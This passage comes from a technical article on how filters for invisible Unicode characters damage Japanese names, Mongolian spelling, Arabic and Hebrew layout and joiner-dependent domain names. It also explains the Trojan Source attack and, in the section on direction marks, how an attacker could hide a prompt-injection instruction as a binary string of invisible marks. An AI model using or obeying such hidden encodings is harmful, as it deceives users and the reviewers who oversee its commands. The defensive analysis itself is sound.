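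Filtering damages regional flags the most, and this damage is the hardest to justify because an exception like the one in Microsoft's email rule needs to cover only three exact strings.

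## Variation selectors in Chinese characters, Mongolian and mathematics

A variation selector often controls only the colour of an emoji, but after a Chinese character it controls a detail most readers would not notice, such as a dot or the slant of a stroke. These details matter mainly in names, because Japanese authorities may record a family's name with one particular shape of a character. Mongolian has its own selectors, which can affect spelling. Mathematicians use a few variation selectors to choose between versions of a symbol.

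### One code point for several shapes

Chinese characters, or ideographs, are also used in Japanese and Korean, and over the centuries their shapes have come to differ between regions. In the character for "bone" (骨, U+9AA8), fonts for mainland China put a small inner corner on the left, while Japanese fonts put it on the right. Unicode gives both shapes the same code point, a policy known as Han unification. Weblio's *異体字セレクタ*, a reposted encyclopedia article, attributes the policy to Unicode's original 16-bit design, which had room for only 65,536 characters, too few for a separate set of ideographs for each country.

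Under this policy, every shape is a variant, including the one a dictionary would list as standard. Since version 5.2, the Unicode code charts have typically shown several national shapes for each ideograph instead of one. The exact shape therefore depends on the font as well as the code point.

A new font can thus change how a name looks without anyone editing the text. Windows Vista did this in Japan when its fonts adopted the shapes of a 2004 national standard. In the surname Tsuji (辻), for example, one dot became two. Masanori Kusunoki of Japan's Digital Agency says in *デジタル庁における文字の取組* (楠, 2026) that this change is why software began to support selectors for ideographs.

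The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Ideographic Variation Database* (Unicode Technical Standard 37, 2026) gives an example in which a writer needs to control a character's shape. A Japanese sentence means roughly "Ms. Ashida is a young lady from Ashiya", and both names begin with the ideograph *ashi* (芦, U+82A6). Any of six shapes would do for the surname, but people customarily write the town's name with an older one. The writer can leave the first *ashi* as it is and put a variation selector after the second. If a filter deletes the selector, the font will draw both characters the same way.

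### The Ideographic Variation Database

An ideographic variation sequence consists of an ideograph and a selector from the second range, which begins at U+E0100. Software should give the pair a special shape only if the Ideographic Variation Database lists that pair. Each entry represents a "glyphic subset", the Consortium's term for some of the shapes acceptable for the ideograph alone. The Consortium never reassigns a sequence to a different subset, so old text keeps its meaning.

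A variation selector means nothing by itself. U+E0100 might determine the shape of the left half of one ideograph and the right half of another. Two sequences for the same ideograph may even stand for the same shape.

Scholars, governments and publishers need different distinctions, so the Consortium lets organisations register their own collections. An organisation describes its collection on a public web page and answers comments for at least 90 days. It must also sign a statement that anyone may use the sequences freely. The sequences go through a similar review, and the registrar then chooses a selector for each.

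Nearly all the registered sequences belong to three Japanese collections. The collection sizes below come from the Unicode Consortium's *Ideographic Variation Database* page, where the latest version listed is dated 3 August 2026.

| Collection | Registered by | Sequences | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe-Japan1 | Adobe | 14,684 | The ideographs in Adobe's character set for Japanese fonts |
| Hanyo-Denshi | Information Technology Standards Commission of Japan | 13,045 | Characters from three government registration systems |
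| Moji_Joho | Information Technology Standards Commission of Japan | 11,392 | Characters for government administration |

Three small collections add another 388. Moji_Joho shares 9,866 of its sequences with Hanyo-Denshi, the older collection it replaces, so the collections contain at most 29,643 different sequences. According to the Unicode Consortium's *The Moji_Joho IVD Collection*, nine Moji_Joho sequences should no longer be used, but they may still occur in older text.

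A selector doesn't always mean that the writer wanted an unusual shape. Adobe's *Duplicate Sequence Identifiers* (2017) explains that the company registered a sequence for every kanji (the Japanese term for an ideograph) in its set, including those with no variants.

A font maps characters to shapes in a table called "cmap". Microsoft's specification for OpenType fonts reserves one part of this table, format 14, for variation sequences. When software finds a selector after an ideograph, it looks up the pair there. According to the documentation of FreeType, a program library for drawing fonts, the pair can be listed as a "default" variant, which uses the ideograph's usual shape, or a "non-default" variant, which has a separate shape in the font. If the font doesn't list the pair, the software ignores the selector and draws the usual shape.

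Deleting the selector therefore changes the display only if the pair is a non-default variant in the reader's font. A customer can see a change that doesn't appear on the developer's computer. Many Japanese fonts support the Adobe sequences, according to the Unicode Consortium's *The Adobe-Japan1 IVD Collection*. Users may need a special font to see the government's shapes correctly, however.

### The many ways to write Watanabe

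The second character of the surname Watanabe has an unusually large number of shapes. Unicode gives its main forms three code points, and moji.or.jp's *First Set IVS of Moji_Joho Collection* (2026) lists the sequences that the government collection has contained for each since 2014:

| Character | Code point | Sequences | Selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 辺 | U+8FBA | 2 | U+E0101 and U+E0102 |
| 邉 | U+9089 | 16 | U+E010F to U+E011D, and U+E011F |
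| 邊 | U+908A | 11 | U+E0108 to U+E0112 |

Suppose a Ms Watanabe uses the shape of 邉 that the collection calls MJ060248. A filter that deletes variation selectors changes her name as follows:

- Before: U+6E21 U+9089 U+E0110, which a suitable font draws with her shape.
- After: U+6E21 U+9089, which the font draws with whatever shape it normally uses for 邉.

The filtered name still reads as Watanabe and still has 邉 rather than 辺 or 邊, because telling these three apart doesn't require a selector. But it no longer shows which of the sixteen shapes of 邉 she uses. If another customer writes the name with a different shape, the two filtered names are identical.

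### What a register, a bank and a publisher lose

Japan's family, resident and commercial registers used to have separate character sets, which distinguished shapes that Unicode unifies. According to the Unicode Consortium's *The Hanyo-Denshi IVD Collection*, a government-funded project compared the three sets between 2002 and 2009. During the project, Japan's national body for character standards asked for separate code points for some of these shapes because government rules required officials to tell them apart. It later proposed the Hanyo-Denshi collection so that government systems could move to Unicode and keep the distinctions.

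In a family register, the selector can be part of the official record. If a clerk copies entries with an AI tool that strips selectors from its input, the new entry may show a form of the character that the family has never used. The error may also spread, since municipal systems exchange names. The Digital Agency's slides for an expert meeting, *地方公共団体情報システムにおける文字の標準化に関する有識者会議（第3回）* (2026), set out a plan for these systems to exchange names in a common administrative character set, with a transition period until 2030 for systems other than the family register.

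According to slides from a February 2026 talk (moji.or.jp, 2026), this set combines about 60,000 characters from the Moji_Joho project with about 10,000 more shapes from family registers. The government's font puts shapes without an international code in Unicode's private-use area, which organisations can fill with their own characters. A filter for invisible characters leaves these private-use characters alone and damages only the names whose shapes depend on a variation selector.

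A bank mainly needs to find the right customer, and whether a missing selector prevents that depends on the search software. The Unicode Consortium describes two methods. The simpler one ignores selectors, so a filtered name still matches. With the other, a query without a selector finds every variant, but a query with one finds only that exact sequence. An employee using the second method who copies Ms Watanabe's name and its selector from an official document would not find the bank's record if a filter had removed the selector there. The bank might also print her name in a shape she doesn't use, which is embarrassing but easier to correct.

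For a publisher, losing a variation selector changes how a character looks. Kano and Ozawa (狩野 and 小澤, 2011), in *IVSのイワタ書体への実装と、相互運用性上の課題について*, describe the demand as seen by Iwata, a Japanese font maker. From about 2009, publishers paid more attention to how many characters a font covered, and growing interest in e-books added to the demand. In February 2011 Iwata began selling 26 fonts that support variation sequences. A layout program can store the choice of shape as formatting, outside the text, but in a plain-text manuscript the selector may be the only record of what the author or editor chose. A proofreading tool that strips it can therefore undo that choice without marking a correction.

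### Compatibility ideographs

Some variant shapes have their own code points despite Han unification. Unicode has 1,002 of these, known as CJK (Chinese, Japanese and Korean) compatibility ideographs. Many were added so that text could move from an older encoding to Unicode and back without changing. Each one is officially equivalent to an ordinary ideograph, so Unicode normalization replaces it with that ideograph, and the difference in shape is lost.

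The Unicode Consortium has therefore defined one standardized variation sequence for each compatibility ideograph. The character for "god" (神, U+795E), for example, has an older form with a different left-hand part, which Unicode encodes as U+FA19. A writer can also request the older form with U+795E U+FE00. Normalization leaves this sequence intact, but a filter that deletes selectors does not:

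| Stored text | After normalization | After deletion of selectors |
|---|---|---|
| U+FA19 | U+795E | U+FA19 |
| U+795E U+FE00 | U+795E U+FE00 | U+795E |

Such a filter leaves a writer who chose the sequence for its durability worse off than one who used the compatibility ideograph. If an application both normalizes and strips its input, the older form disappears in both cases.

Japanese naming law makes this distinction too. *日本の人名用漢字と漢字コードの齟齬* (安岡 and 安岡) explains that the legal list of characters for children's names clearly separates the old and new forms of this left-hand part. The same list has only one form of the part that means "grass", though that part also has several printed shapes. A developer can't tell from the size of a difference whether it matters legally.

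These sequences use selectors from the first range, which also contains the two that choose between emoji and text style. A filter that keeps selectors from this range only after emoji will therefore damage Japanese names.

### Mongolian letters and mathematical symbols

The traditional Mongolian script is an alphabet with connected letters, written in vertical columns. As in Arabic, a letter's shape depends on its position in the word, but in Mongolian it can also depend on nearby letters and on the word itself. For example, the letter n normally has a dot when followed by a vowel but not when followed by a consonant.

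Software can apply such rules, but some words don't follow them. For these words, Unicode has four free variation selectors (U+180B to U+180D and U+180F), which a writer puts after a letter to choose another of its shapes. If a filter removes the selector, the software goes back to the shape given by the rules. This can visibly misspell the word and sometimes make it ambiguous, since an n without its dot in the middle of a word looks like an a.

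Unicode's list of Mongolian sequences is in dispute. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) record an April discussion in which Liang Hai said that some of the listed sequences mislead software developers. Ken Whistler thought it would be enough to document which ones the Chinese standard for Mongolian uses, and Roozbeh Pournader was not sure that deprecating the others was the right solution. The committee took no action, so developers cannot assume that Mongolian writers need every sequence on the list.

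Mathematical sequences are much less of a problem. For instance, U+222A U+FE00 draws the union sign (∪) with serifs, the small strokes at the ends of its lines, but the sign means the same without them. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* lists ten new sequences for mathematical operators and a script small z, and seventeen for CJK strokes, which are symbols for the individual strokes of an ideograph.

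A mathematician could use two versions of the script z for two different variables, and deleting the selector that distinguishes them would then make a formula wrong. Selectors aren't meant for this. Unicode normally gives separate code points to shapes with clearly different meanings, as it did for the two forms of the letter a (a and ɑ) that represent different sounds in the International Phonetic Alphabet.

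### Is the base character good enough?

For ideographs too, the base character should be a harmless substitute for the whole sequence, and the Consortium makes registrants responsible for following this principle. However, the Consortium has widened its definition of a variant for the database so that fewer rare shapes need new code points. For some of these shapes, the registrant must provide evidence that people generally accept them as variants.

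The principle works well for most things people ask an AI assistant to do. A summary or an English translation of an article about Ms Watanabe will be the same whether or not the model receives the selector. Japanese officials also accept substitutes. For ordinary administration they use JIS X 0213, a national standard with far fewer characters, and they use the larger set for cases such as names in the family register. The Digital Agency publishes a table of which JIS X 0213 character can replace each character in the larger set. An official who uses the table knows that a character has been replaced, but the user of an AI application with a silent filter does not.

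Even a shape that began as a clerk's mistake may now be part of someone's legal name, and a filter cannot tell whether the family cares about the distinction, though some distinctions look too small to deserve much protection. According to the talk on moji.or.jp, certain shapes began as writing mistakes or poor copies, which computers then preserved, while others were deliberate. Digital Agency (2024) slides describe an AI tool that helps municipalities match their old characters to the new set. Many of the candidates differ so slightly that the agency expected the tool to offer staff several options when it could not tell them apart.

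The Unicode Consortium suggests variation sequences as a way for scholars to record an odd or mistaken shape in a historical text while still connecting it to the normal character. Deleting the selector removes that detail, although the text remains readable.

Mongolian fits the principle worst, because its selectors can affect how a word is spelled, and the base letter in its usual shape may be wrong. In a Japanese name, any reader will recognise the base character, but it may not be the form in the family register, which matters legally and personally. Even if the input keeps the selector, a model may leave it out when it writes the name. An application that fills in official forms should therefore copy the name from the stored record, not from the model's output.

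## Direction marks and controls in Arabic and Hebrew text

Deleting a direction mark can move punctuation, numbers or whole phrases to another place on the line. Often this only puts an exclamation mark on the wrong side of a word, but it can also scramble a phone number. The letters themselves stay the same, whereas deleting a variation selector can change the shape of a character.

### How software orders mixed text

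Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, while the numbers and English names inside them run from left to right. Unicode stores the text in logical order, roughly the order in which a person types and reads it. The first letter of a Hebrew word is stored first and displayed at the right-hand end of the word. The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm calculates the display order from the stored order.

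The current specification, edited by Goregaokar and Leroy (2026), gives every character a direction type. Letters are "strong" because they have a fixed direction. Digits, currency signs, commas, and plus and minus signs are "weak". Spaces, quotation marks and exclamation marks are "neutral" and take their direction from the text around them. The direction marks are also strong. LRM behaves like a Latin letter, RLM like a Hebrew letter and ALM like an Arabic letter.

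Without any paired controls, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the direction of each paragraph, which is the direction of the first strong character unless the application has set one (rules P2 and P3).
2. It decides which weak characters belong to a number. The full stop in 19.95 does, but a plus sign that isn't between two digits becomes neutral (rules W1 to W7).
3. It gives each neutral character a direction. If the text on both sides runs the same way, the neutral character follows it (rule N1). Otherwise it takes the direction of the paragraph (rule N2).
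4. It gives every character a level, even for left-to-right text and odd for right-to-left text, and reverses stretches of the line, starting with the highest level (rules I1, I2 and L2).

In an English paragraph with a Hebrew phrase, the last step reverses only the phrase. In a Hebrew paragraph with an English phrase, it reverses the phrase first and then the whole line, so the English still reads left to right.

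### An exclamation mark and two plus signs

The examples below, like those in the specification, use capital letters for right-to-left letters and lower-case letters for left-to-right ones. The first has the Hebrew word *shalom* and an exclamation mark inside an English sentence.

| Step | Without RLM | With RLM after the exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | `he said "SHALOM!" and left` | `he said "SHALOM![RLM]" and left` |
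| Paragraph direction (P2, P3) | Left to right, from the h of "he" | The same |
| Strong character before "!" | Hebrew letter | Hebrew letter |
| Next strong character after "!" | The a of "and" | RLM |
| Direction of "!" | Left to right, because the two sides differ (N2) | Right to left, because the two sides agree (N1) |
| Display (L2) | `he said "MOLAHS!" and left` | `he said "!MOLAHS" and left` |

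A Hebrew reader starts at the right-hand end of the word. Without the RLM, the exclamation mark is at that end and seems to come before the word. Deleting the mark therefore has this effect:

- Before: U+05E9 U+05DC U+05D5 U+05DD U+0021 U+200F, with the exclamation mark after the word.
- After: U+05E9 U+05DC U+05D5 U+05DD U+0021, with the exclamation mark apparently before it.

The programming language C++ causes the opposite problem in a Hebrew sentence. Suppose the stored text is `I LEARNED c++ YESTERDAY`:

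1. The first strong character is Hebrew, so the paragraph runs from right to left.
2. Neither plus sign stands between two digits, so both become neutral (W4 and W6).
3. The strong character before the plus signs is the Latin c, and the next one after them is Hebrew. The two sides differ, so the plus signs take the paragraph's direction (N2).
4. The reader sees `YADRETSEY ++c DENRAEL I`, with the plus signs on the wrong side of the c.

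Adding an LRM after the second plus sign changes step 3. The plus signs now have left-to-right characters on both sides, so they become left-to-right too (N1), and the text displays as `YADRETSEY c++ DENRAEL I`.

Reordering can turn a phone number in Arabic text into a wrong number. When the nearest strong character before a digit is an Arabic letter, the bidirectional algorithm reclassifies the digit as an Arabic number (rule W2). A hyphen joins only European numbers, so the hyphen in 555-1234 becomes neutral and takes a right-to-left direction, and the reader sees 1234-555. A left-to-right mark (LRM) before the first digit prevents this, and a filter that deletes the LRM brings the wrong number back. Hebrew letters do not reclassify digits, so the same number stays intact in Hebrew text.

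Software inserts direction marks too. Goregaokar and Leroy give the example of a row of links at the bottom of a web page, joined by hyphens. In a Hebrew translation that leaves "programs" and "business" in English, the hyphen between those two words takes their direction. The links "advertising programs" and "business solutions" then appear as "advertising business" and "programs solutions". The simplest fix is to put an RLM in every separator.

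### Embeddings, overrides and isolates

A direction mark cannot fix the display order of a Hebrew title that contains an English word and appears in an English sentence. The writer needs a paired control instead. This case is common because Hebrew and Arabic writers often leave brand names and technical terms in Latin letters.

An embedded phrase affects the surrounding text much as a strong letter would, whereas an isolated phrase counts as one neutral character. An override forces a direction on the letters themselves. It can be useful for a part number that mixes English letters, Hebrew letters and digits, but Goregaokar and Leroy advise avoiding overrides wherever possible, for security reasons.

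Their example of a book title followed by a price shows why isolates work better than embeddings. The stored text is `it is called "AN INTRODUCTION TO java" - $19.95 in hardcover.` Applying the rules to this text gives the last two displays in the table.

| Controls around the title | Display |
|---|---|
| Isolate (RLI before, PDI after) | `it is called "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA" - $19.95 in hardcover.` |
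| Embedding (RLE before, PDF after) | `it is called "$19.95 - "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA in hardcover.` |
| None | `it is called "OT NOITCUDORTNI NA java" - $19.95 in hardcover.` |
| RLI before, closing PDI missing | `it is called ".java" - $19.95 in hardcover OT NOITCUDORTNI NA` |

With an embedding, the price joins the Hebrew title and appears to its left. Without any controls, the price stays in place, but "java" moves to the right of the Hebrew words, so a Hebrew reader sees it at the start of the title. Losing only the closing character does the most damage, because the isolate then continues to the end of the paragraph and includes the price and the rest of the sentence. An unmatched closing character has no effect. A filter that removes paired controls should therefore remove both characters, or the opening one if it can remove only one.

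Unicode introduced isolates in version 6.3, after it became clear that embeddings usually affect the surrounding text too much. It left embeddings unchanged because older documents may depend on them. Isolates are especially useful when software inserts a name, title or link into a sentence. If the developer doesn't know what language the inserted text will be in, the software can put a first-strong isolate (FSI, U+2068) before it and a PDI after it. The algorithm then takes the direction from the first strong character of the inserted text. This sometimes gives the wrong direction, but it works for most text, even when the inserted text mixes scripts.

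An isolate around a link does not keep the parts of the link in order. If a web address contains two neighbouring folders with Hebrew names, stored as `/IJ/KL/`, an English page shows them as `/LK/JI/`, so the second folder appears first. Goregaokar and Leroy recommend that software lay out each part of the address separately, which requires no extra characters in the address.

### What people see and what a model reads

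Direction marks and controls affect only the display. Under the specification, software should ignore them when comparing text or finding word boundaries. If a filter deletes them before the text reaches a language model, the letters, digits and punctuation keep their stored order. The model still receives the phone number as 555-1234 and "java" as the last word of the title, so it can probably answer questions about both correctly.

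Filtering out direction controls can reverse the meaning of a sentence for its reader. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) gives an Arabic sentence that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". It begins with "YouTube" and ends with "Google", both in Latin letters, and an embedding makes the whole sentence run from right to left. Without the embedding, a left-to-right paragraph shows "YouTube" at the left end and "Google" at the right. An Arabic reader, who starts at the right, then reads that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

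If a filter removed the embedding, an assistant could correctly answer that Google owns YouTube, then appear to contradict itself when it quoted the sentence as evidence. The user would probably blame the model, and a developer who checked the stored text would find the words in the correct order.

Filtering matters less for web pages, which can mark direction in HTML. Goregaokar and Leroy recommend that web developers use this markup instead of the invisible controls. A program that extracts plain text from a page should replace the markup with the equivalent characters, but Goregaokar and Leroy acknowledge that most software does not. Text from a web page may therefore have lost its direction information before it reaches any security filter.

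A right-to-left override can make text display in a different order from how it is stored. If someone stores "drawer" after the override, the screen shows "reward", but a model receives the letters of "drawer". Deleting the override makes the display match what the model reads.

### Trojan Source

In November 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge disclosed an attack on programmers that exploits such mismatches. Most compilers, the programs that turn source code into a form a computer can run, accept paired controls inside comments and quoted text. An attacker can use these controls to rearrange a line of code on the screen, for example to make an instruction look like part of a harmless comment. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) explains that a reviewer may then approve code that differs from what the compiler will run. Boucher and Anderson found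 that the problem affected most compilers, code editors and online code repositories.

Yarbrough, who wrote the vulnerability note for the US security coordination centre CERT/CC, called a ban on direction controls in programming languages and compilers the simplest defence. Boucher and Anderson, in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, wanted languages to prohibit only unclosed controls in comments and quoted text, and editors to make the controls visible. A complete ban would also have conflicted with the JavaScript standard. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, pointed out in a statement reproduced by CERT/CC that the standard requires support for these characters.

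The parties also disagreed about the source of the problem. The official description, which appears in Tenable's *CVE-2021-42574*, calls it an issue in the Bidirectional Algorithm. A note in the same entry gives the Unicode Consortium's view that it arises from the nature of international text.

Later examples support the Consortium on this point. Unicode Technical Standard 55, the Consortium's guidance on source code, edited by Leroy and Davis, contains misleading programs that a ban on paired controls would not catch. In one, two RLMs surround the operator `<<`, which shifts a number's binary digits to the left. The marks make the operator run right to left, so the algorithm displays it as its mirror image, `>>`, a shift to the right. Another program, which uses no invisible characters, seems to loop over the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last, but the stored range goes from last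 to first, so the loop never runs.

Leroy and Davis conclude that software should not prohibit direction characters. They recommend that code editors divide each line into the units that matter to the compiler, such as names, operators and quoted text, and keep these units in a fixed order. The Bidirectional Algorithm then arranges only the letters inside each unit. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has done this since version 1.66, apart from a small difference in comments.

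The standard provides a conversion program for code shown in a plain terminal or an email. It removes LRMs and RLMs from the spaces between units, then inserts an LRM wherever right-to-left text might affect what follows. It also closes any controls left open inside a comment. If an unclosed control in quoted text could affect the code after it, the program reports an error, because adding a character to the quoted text might change what the software does.

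*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists Trojan Source among the threats to AI agents that write and run code, because a person might approve an administrator-level command that differs from the one on the screen. Stripping direction controls from the model's input does not prevent this, since the person needs an accurate display of the command the agent is about to run.

### Domain names and email addresses

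Domain names need stricter rules than documents, because a name that looks like another can send someone to the wrong website. *Right-to-Left Scripts for Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)* (RFC 5893; Alvestrand and Karp, 2010) states that embeddings and overrides are not used in labels, the parts between the dots. Its list of permitted character types also excludes isolates, which did not exist in 2010. The domain-name standards also prohibit direction marks, so the visible characters alone must display clearly.

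RFC 5893 tries to ensure this with six conditions, known as the Bidi rule. They apply to every label of a domain name that contains right-to-left text:

| | Right-to-left label | Left-to-right label |
|---|---|---|
| First character | Right-to-left letter | Left-to-right letter |
| Letters of the other direction | None | None |
| Digits | European or Arabic, but not both | European only |
| Last character, ignoring combining marks | Right-to-left letter or digit | Left-to-right letter or European digit |

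The rule is meant to keep two different labels from looking the same in a paragraph of a given direction, and to keep the characters of one label from appearing among those of the next. For example, the Hebrew letter alef followed by 5 and 5 followed by alef look identical in an English paragraph. The rule permits only the first, because a label must begin with a letter.

An earlier version from 2003 required a label with right-to-left text to end in a right-to-left letter. This excluded Dhivehi, the official language of the Maldives, from domain names, because every Dhivehi word ends in a combining mark.

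Even the newer rule cannot prevent every confusing display. Alvestrand and Karp did not want to invalidate the many existing domain names that begin with a digit. If such a label follows a Hebrew one, the digits may seem to belong to the Hebrew label. Two neighbouring Hebrew labels also appear in reverse order in an English paragraph, and the rule is not meant to correct this.

In the email address `"Joey" <joe31834@gmail.com>`, "Joey" is the display name. The Unicode Consortium's email profile, part of Technical Standard 39, allows LRM, RLM and ALM in display names. It forbids embeddings, overrides and isolates there because they could change the order of characters outside the quotation marks. The part before the @ sign may not contain any of these marks or controls.

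The Consortium adds that these restrictions are not enough to stop a display name from mixing with the address on the screen. It suggests that email programs put isolates, or an equivalent, around each part when they display it, although the profile prohibits isolates in what the sender writes.

### Marks versus paired controls in ordinary text

The email profile suggests a rule for AI applications, which is to keep the three direction marks and delete all paired controls. The rule is easy to program, and it makes sense because a mark acts like one extra letter, whereas a paired control can rearrange everything up to the end of the paragraph.

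The reason is weaker for ordinary text than for a display name, which is short and always appears next to an address that an attacker may want to disguise. A paragraph of Arabic may contain a quotation, a product name and a price, and an isolate may be the only way to keep them in order. Goregaokar and Leroy recommend isolates for inserted text, so the rule would delete characters that software adds when it follows current advice. It would also leave the YouTube sentence reading the wrong way round. This is acceptable in an application that only uses a model to classify messages, but not in one that edits or translates documents.

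The rule would also leave an attacker with usable characters. Direction marks alone can produce the misleading `<<`. For prompt injection, a character's effect on the display hardly matters, because an attacker can encode text with any two invisible characters, such as LRM for 0 and RLM for 1. A long row of marks could then spell out an instruction, much as one of Graves's methods did with the ZWNJ.

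Checking that every opening control has a closing one helps with layout but does not prevent hidden messages either. A series of empty isolates passes this check, and the algorithm allows up to 125 levels of nesting, far more than a writer needs. A filter can safely delete an empty isolate between two spaces, since the spaces take the same direction with or without it. It can also delete the second of two identical marks in a row.

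For other cases, an application could calculate the display order with and without a particular character, in both paragraph directions, and delete the character if the order stays the same. This test would also delete many characters that legitimate software inserted. The row of web links has an RLM in every separator, though only one may be necessary, and software that wraps every inserted name in an isolate often does so needlessly. Deleting these characters would not change the current display, but Leroy and Davis insert some LRMs that have no immediate effect because a later edit to the line could make them necessary.

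Filters should treat overrides separately from isolates and embeddings, because overrides have few ordinary uses and only they can make "drawer" look like "reward". A filter could reasonably remove overrides by default and make an exception for applications that handle part numbers. Embeddings are harder to judge because older Arabic and Hebrew documents may depend on them, and replacing them with isolates can change the intended layout.

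## Rules for joiners in domain names and identifiers

Domain-name software once deleted every joiner. It now accepts or rejects each one according to the characters around it. This change made correctly spelled Persian and Sinhala names possible, but two different names can now look identical if one contains a joiner with no visible effect. Programming language designers face the same trade-off for variable and function names, and they still disagree about it.

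### From deletion to context

The Domain Name System stores names in unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens. A set of standards called IDNA allows other scripts by converting each label written in them into a code that begins with "xn--". The system then looks for an exact match, so labels with different codes make different names, however similar the labels look.

The first version, IDNA2003, dropped ZWJ and ZWNJ before converting a label. The Persian spellings of "a letter" and "names of" differ only by a ZWNJ, so both led to the same address. Klensin (2010) explains in the background document *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA)* (RFC 5894) that the revised standard stopped doing this because a single rule for every context had proved impractical. Some scripts need the joiners for ordinary words, while in others they have no visible effect.

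The revised standard, IDNA2008, forbids every character it does not expressly allow. It puts the joiners in a category where each character needs a rule about the characters around it and is forbidden until that rule exists.

In April 2008 the drafts of the standard had no usable rule for joiners. Alireza Saleh of Iran's domain registry, nic.ir, asked the standard's mailing list where to find the rule and whether there was a sample for the Arabic script (Saleh 2008, *ZWNJ and CONTEXT*). Erik van der Poel of Google replied that no real rule existed yet and pointed to Unicode's own rules for identifiers. Paul Hoffman quoted the draft wording, which allowed a joiner only between two characters of the same script, and only in scripts where joiners visibly change their neighbours. The draft left out the pattern that software would need to test this. Klensin replied that the final rule might cover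 only Indic scripts or Arabic as well, depending on advice from people who used the Arabic script.

Saleh then found a weakness in a candidate pattern based on joining types. The pattern would accept a ZWNJ after the Arabic letters tah and zah, where the ZWNJ is usually invisible. Pournader answered that its visibility depends on the font. Some fonts, designed only for the Arabic language, use one shape where Persian needs two, while a good Persian font shows the difference. Three days after Saleh's first message, *ZWNJ Confusing Cases* (Al-Zoman, 2008) listed more such cases for a working group on Arabic-script domain names.

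Saleh asked whether the rule could name individual letters. Ken Whistler thought this would complicate the rule for no real gain, since it only had to exclude the ZWNJ from contexts where the character is meaningless. Registries could make finer distinctions by accepting the ZWNJ only in actual Persian words and rejecting it in Arabic ones, which don't need it. Klensin thought a more precise test would lower the risk of confusing names, but that every registry and every program that looks up names would have to run it, including those that never handle Arabic.

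Deleting the joiners still appealed to some participants. In a March 2009 discussion of an alternative proposal, van der Poel pointed out that deletion would remove the need for complicated rules. Saleh (2009) replied in *Eszett and IDNAv2 vs IDNA2008* that the ZWNJ is essential for Persian, Pashto, Kurdish and Urdu, and is safe in domain names if software applies the context rule. IDNA2008, published in August 2010, kept the rule.

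The change caused a problem for names already registered. Under the old standard, anyone who typed "a letter" reached the domain registered as "names of". Under the new one, somebody else could register "a letter", and where a user ended up would depend on which version of the standard the browser followed. Klensin lists several ways for a registry to handle this. It can refuse the joiners, offer existing holders the new spelling first, register both spellings to the same person, allow only the existing holder to add the second spelling, or leave the matter to the market.

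### The domain-name rules, step by step

*IDNA Code Points* (RFC 5892, Faltstrom 2010) lists the CONTEXTJ rules, for joiners that require a context, in an appendix. The rules rely on the joining types of cursive letters and on the virama, the Indic sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel and often merges the consonant with the next one.

For every ZWNJ in a label, software does the following:

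1. It looks at the character immediately before the ZWNJ. If that is a virama, it accepts the ZWNJ.
2. Otherwise it goes back from the ZWNJ, skipping transparent characters such as vowel marks. The first other character must be able to connect to the letter after it (dual-joining or left-joining).
3. It goes forward from the ZWNJ in the same way. The first other character must be able to connect to the letter before it (dual-joining or right-joining).
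4. If both letters pass, it accepts the ZWNJ. If not, it rejects it.

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to this pattern, in which the letters stand for joining types and the star means "any number, including none":

`{L,D} T* ZWNJ T* {R,D}`

Software accepts a ZWJ if the character immediately before it is a virama and rejects it otherwise. In both rules, "before" refers to the stored order, so a script's direction makes no difference.

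Most of IDNA's other context rules apply to visible characters. For example, the middle dot is allowed only between two l's, as in Catalan. The joiner rules are the only context rules that a program must check whenever it looks up a name, not just when a registry accepts one.

The published text did not make clear whether every ZWNJ in a label had to pass. After a reader raised the question, Hoffman (2012), in *confusing notation in the ZERO WIDTH NON-JOINER contextual rule*, asked the standard's authors to settle it. Simon Josefsson, who had written an implementation, replied that programs already treated the rule differently. A day later, Fältström (2012) published a correction in *RFC Errata* that requires software to test each ZWNJ separately and reject the label if any of them fails.

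Programs that follow the standard therefore reject a bad label instead of trying to repair it. The library documented in HexDocs' *Unicode.IDNA.Context*, for instance, returns either "ok" or an error for the whole label. Rejection suits domain names because the person registering one can choose another spelling.

### Unicode's stricter rules

The August 2026 version of Unicode Technical Standard 39 has three rules, A1, A2 and B, for other kinds of identifiers, such as user names and the names in a program.

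| Rule | Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | `$LJ $T* ZWNJ $RJ` | The ZWNJ separates two letters that would otherwise connect |
| A2 | `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWNJ $M₁* $L` | The ZWNJ follows a consonant with a virama and comes before another letter |
| B | `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWJ (?!$D)` | The ZWJ follows a consonant with a virama, and no dependent vowel sign comes next |

The abbreviations stand for groups of characters:

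- `$LJ` is a dual-joining or left-joining letter, and `$RJ` a dual-joining or right-joining one.
- `$T` is a transparent character.
- `$L` is any letter, and `$V` is a virama.
- `$M` is any nonspacing mark (a mark drawn on or around a letter), and `$M₁` is one whose combining class is not zero. The combining class is a number that Unicode uses to put several marks on one letter into a standard order.
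- `$D` is a dependent vowel, a sign that attaches to a consonant. The notation `(?!$D)` means that the next character must not be one.

Under all three rules, the characters in the pattern must belong to one script, apart from those that several scripts share, and the text must be in NFC, the most common normalized form.

These rules are stricter than CONTEXTJ. A1 skips vowel marks before the ZWNJ but not after it. CONTEXTJ accepts any joiner that follows a virama, but A2 and B also require a letter before the virama. A2 requires another letter after the ZWNJ, because otherwise there is no second consonant to keep separate. B excludes a vowel sign after the ZWJ, because the characters then do not form a consonant cluster.

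According to the Unicode Consortium, any identifier that passes A1, A2 and B also passes CONTEXTJ. The published patterns allow a small exception, because `$M₁*` permits another mark, such as a Vedic pitch mark, between the virama and the joiner, whereas CONTEXTJ accepts only a virama immediately before the joiner. Such sequences must be extremely rare in names, but a developer who needs both guarantees should run both tests.

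### What the rules accept and reject

The Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala words in the table are the Consortium's examples. The other rows show two kinds of misuse and three cases in which the rules give different results.

| Case | Characters around the joiner | CONTEXTJ | A1, A2 and B |
|---|---|---|---|
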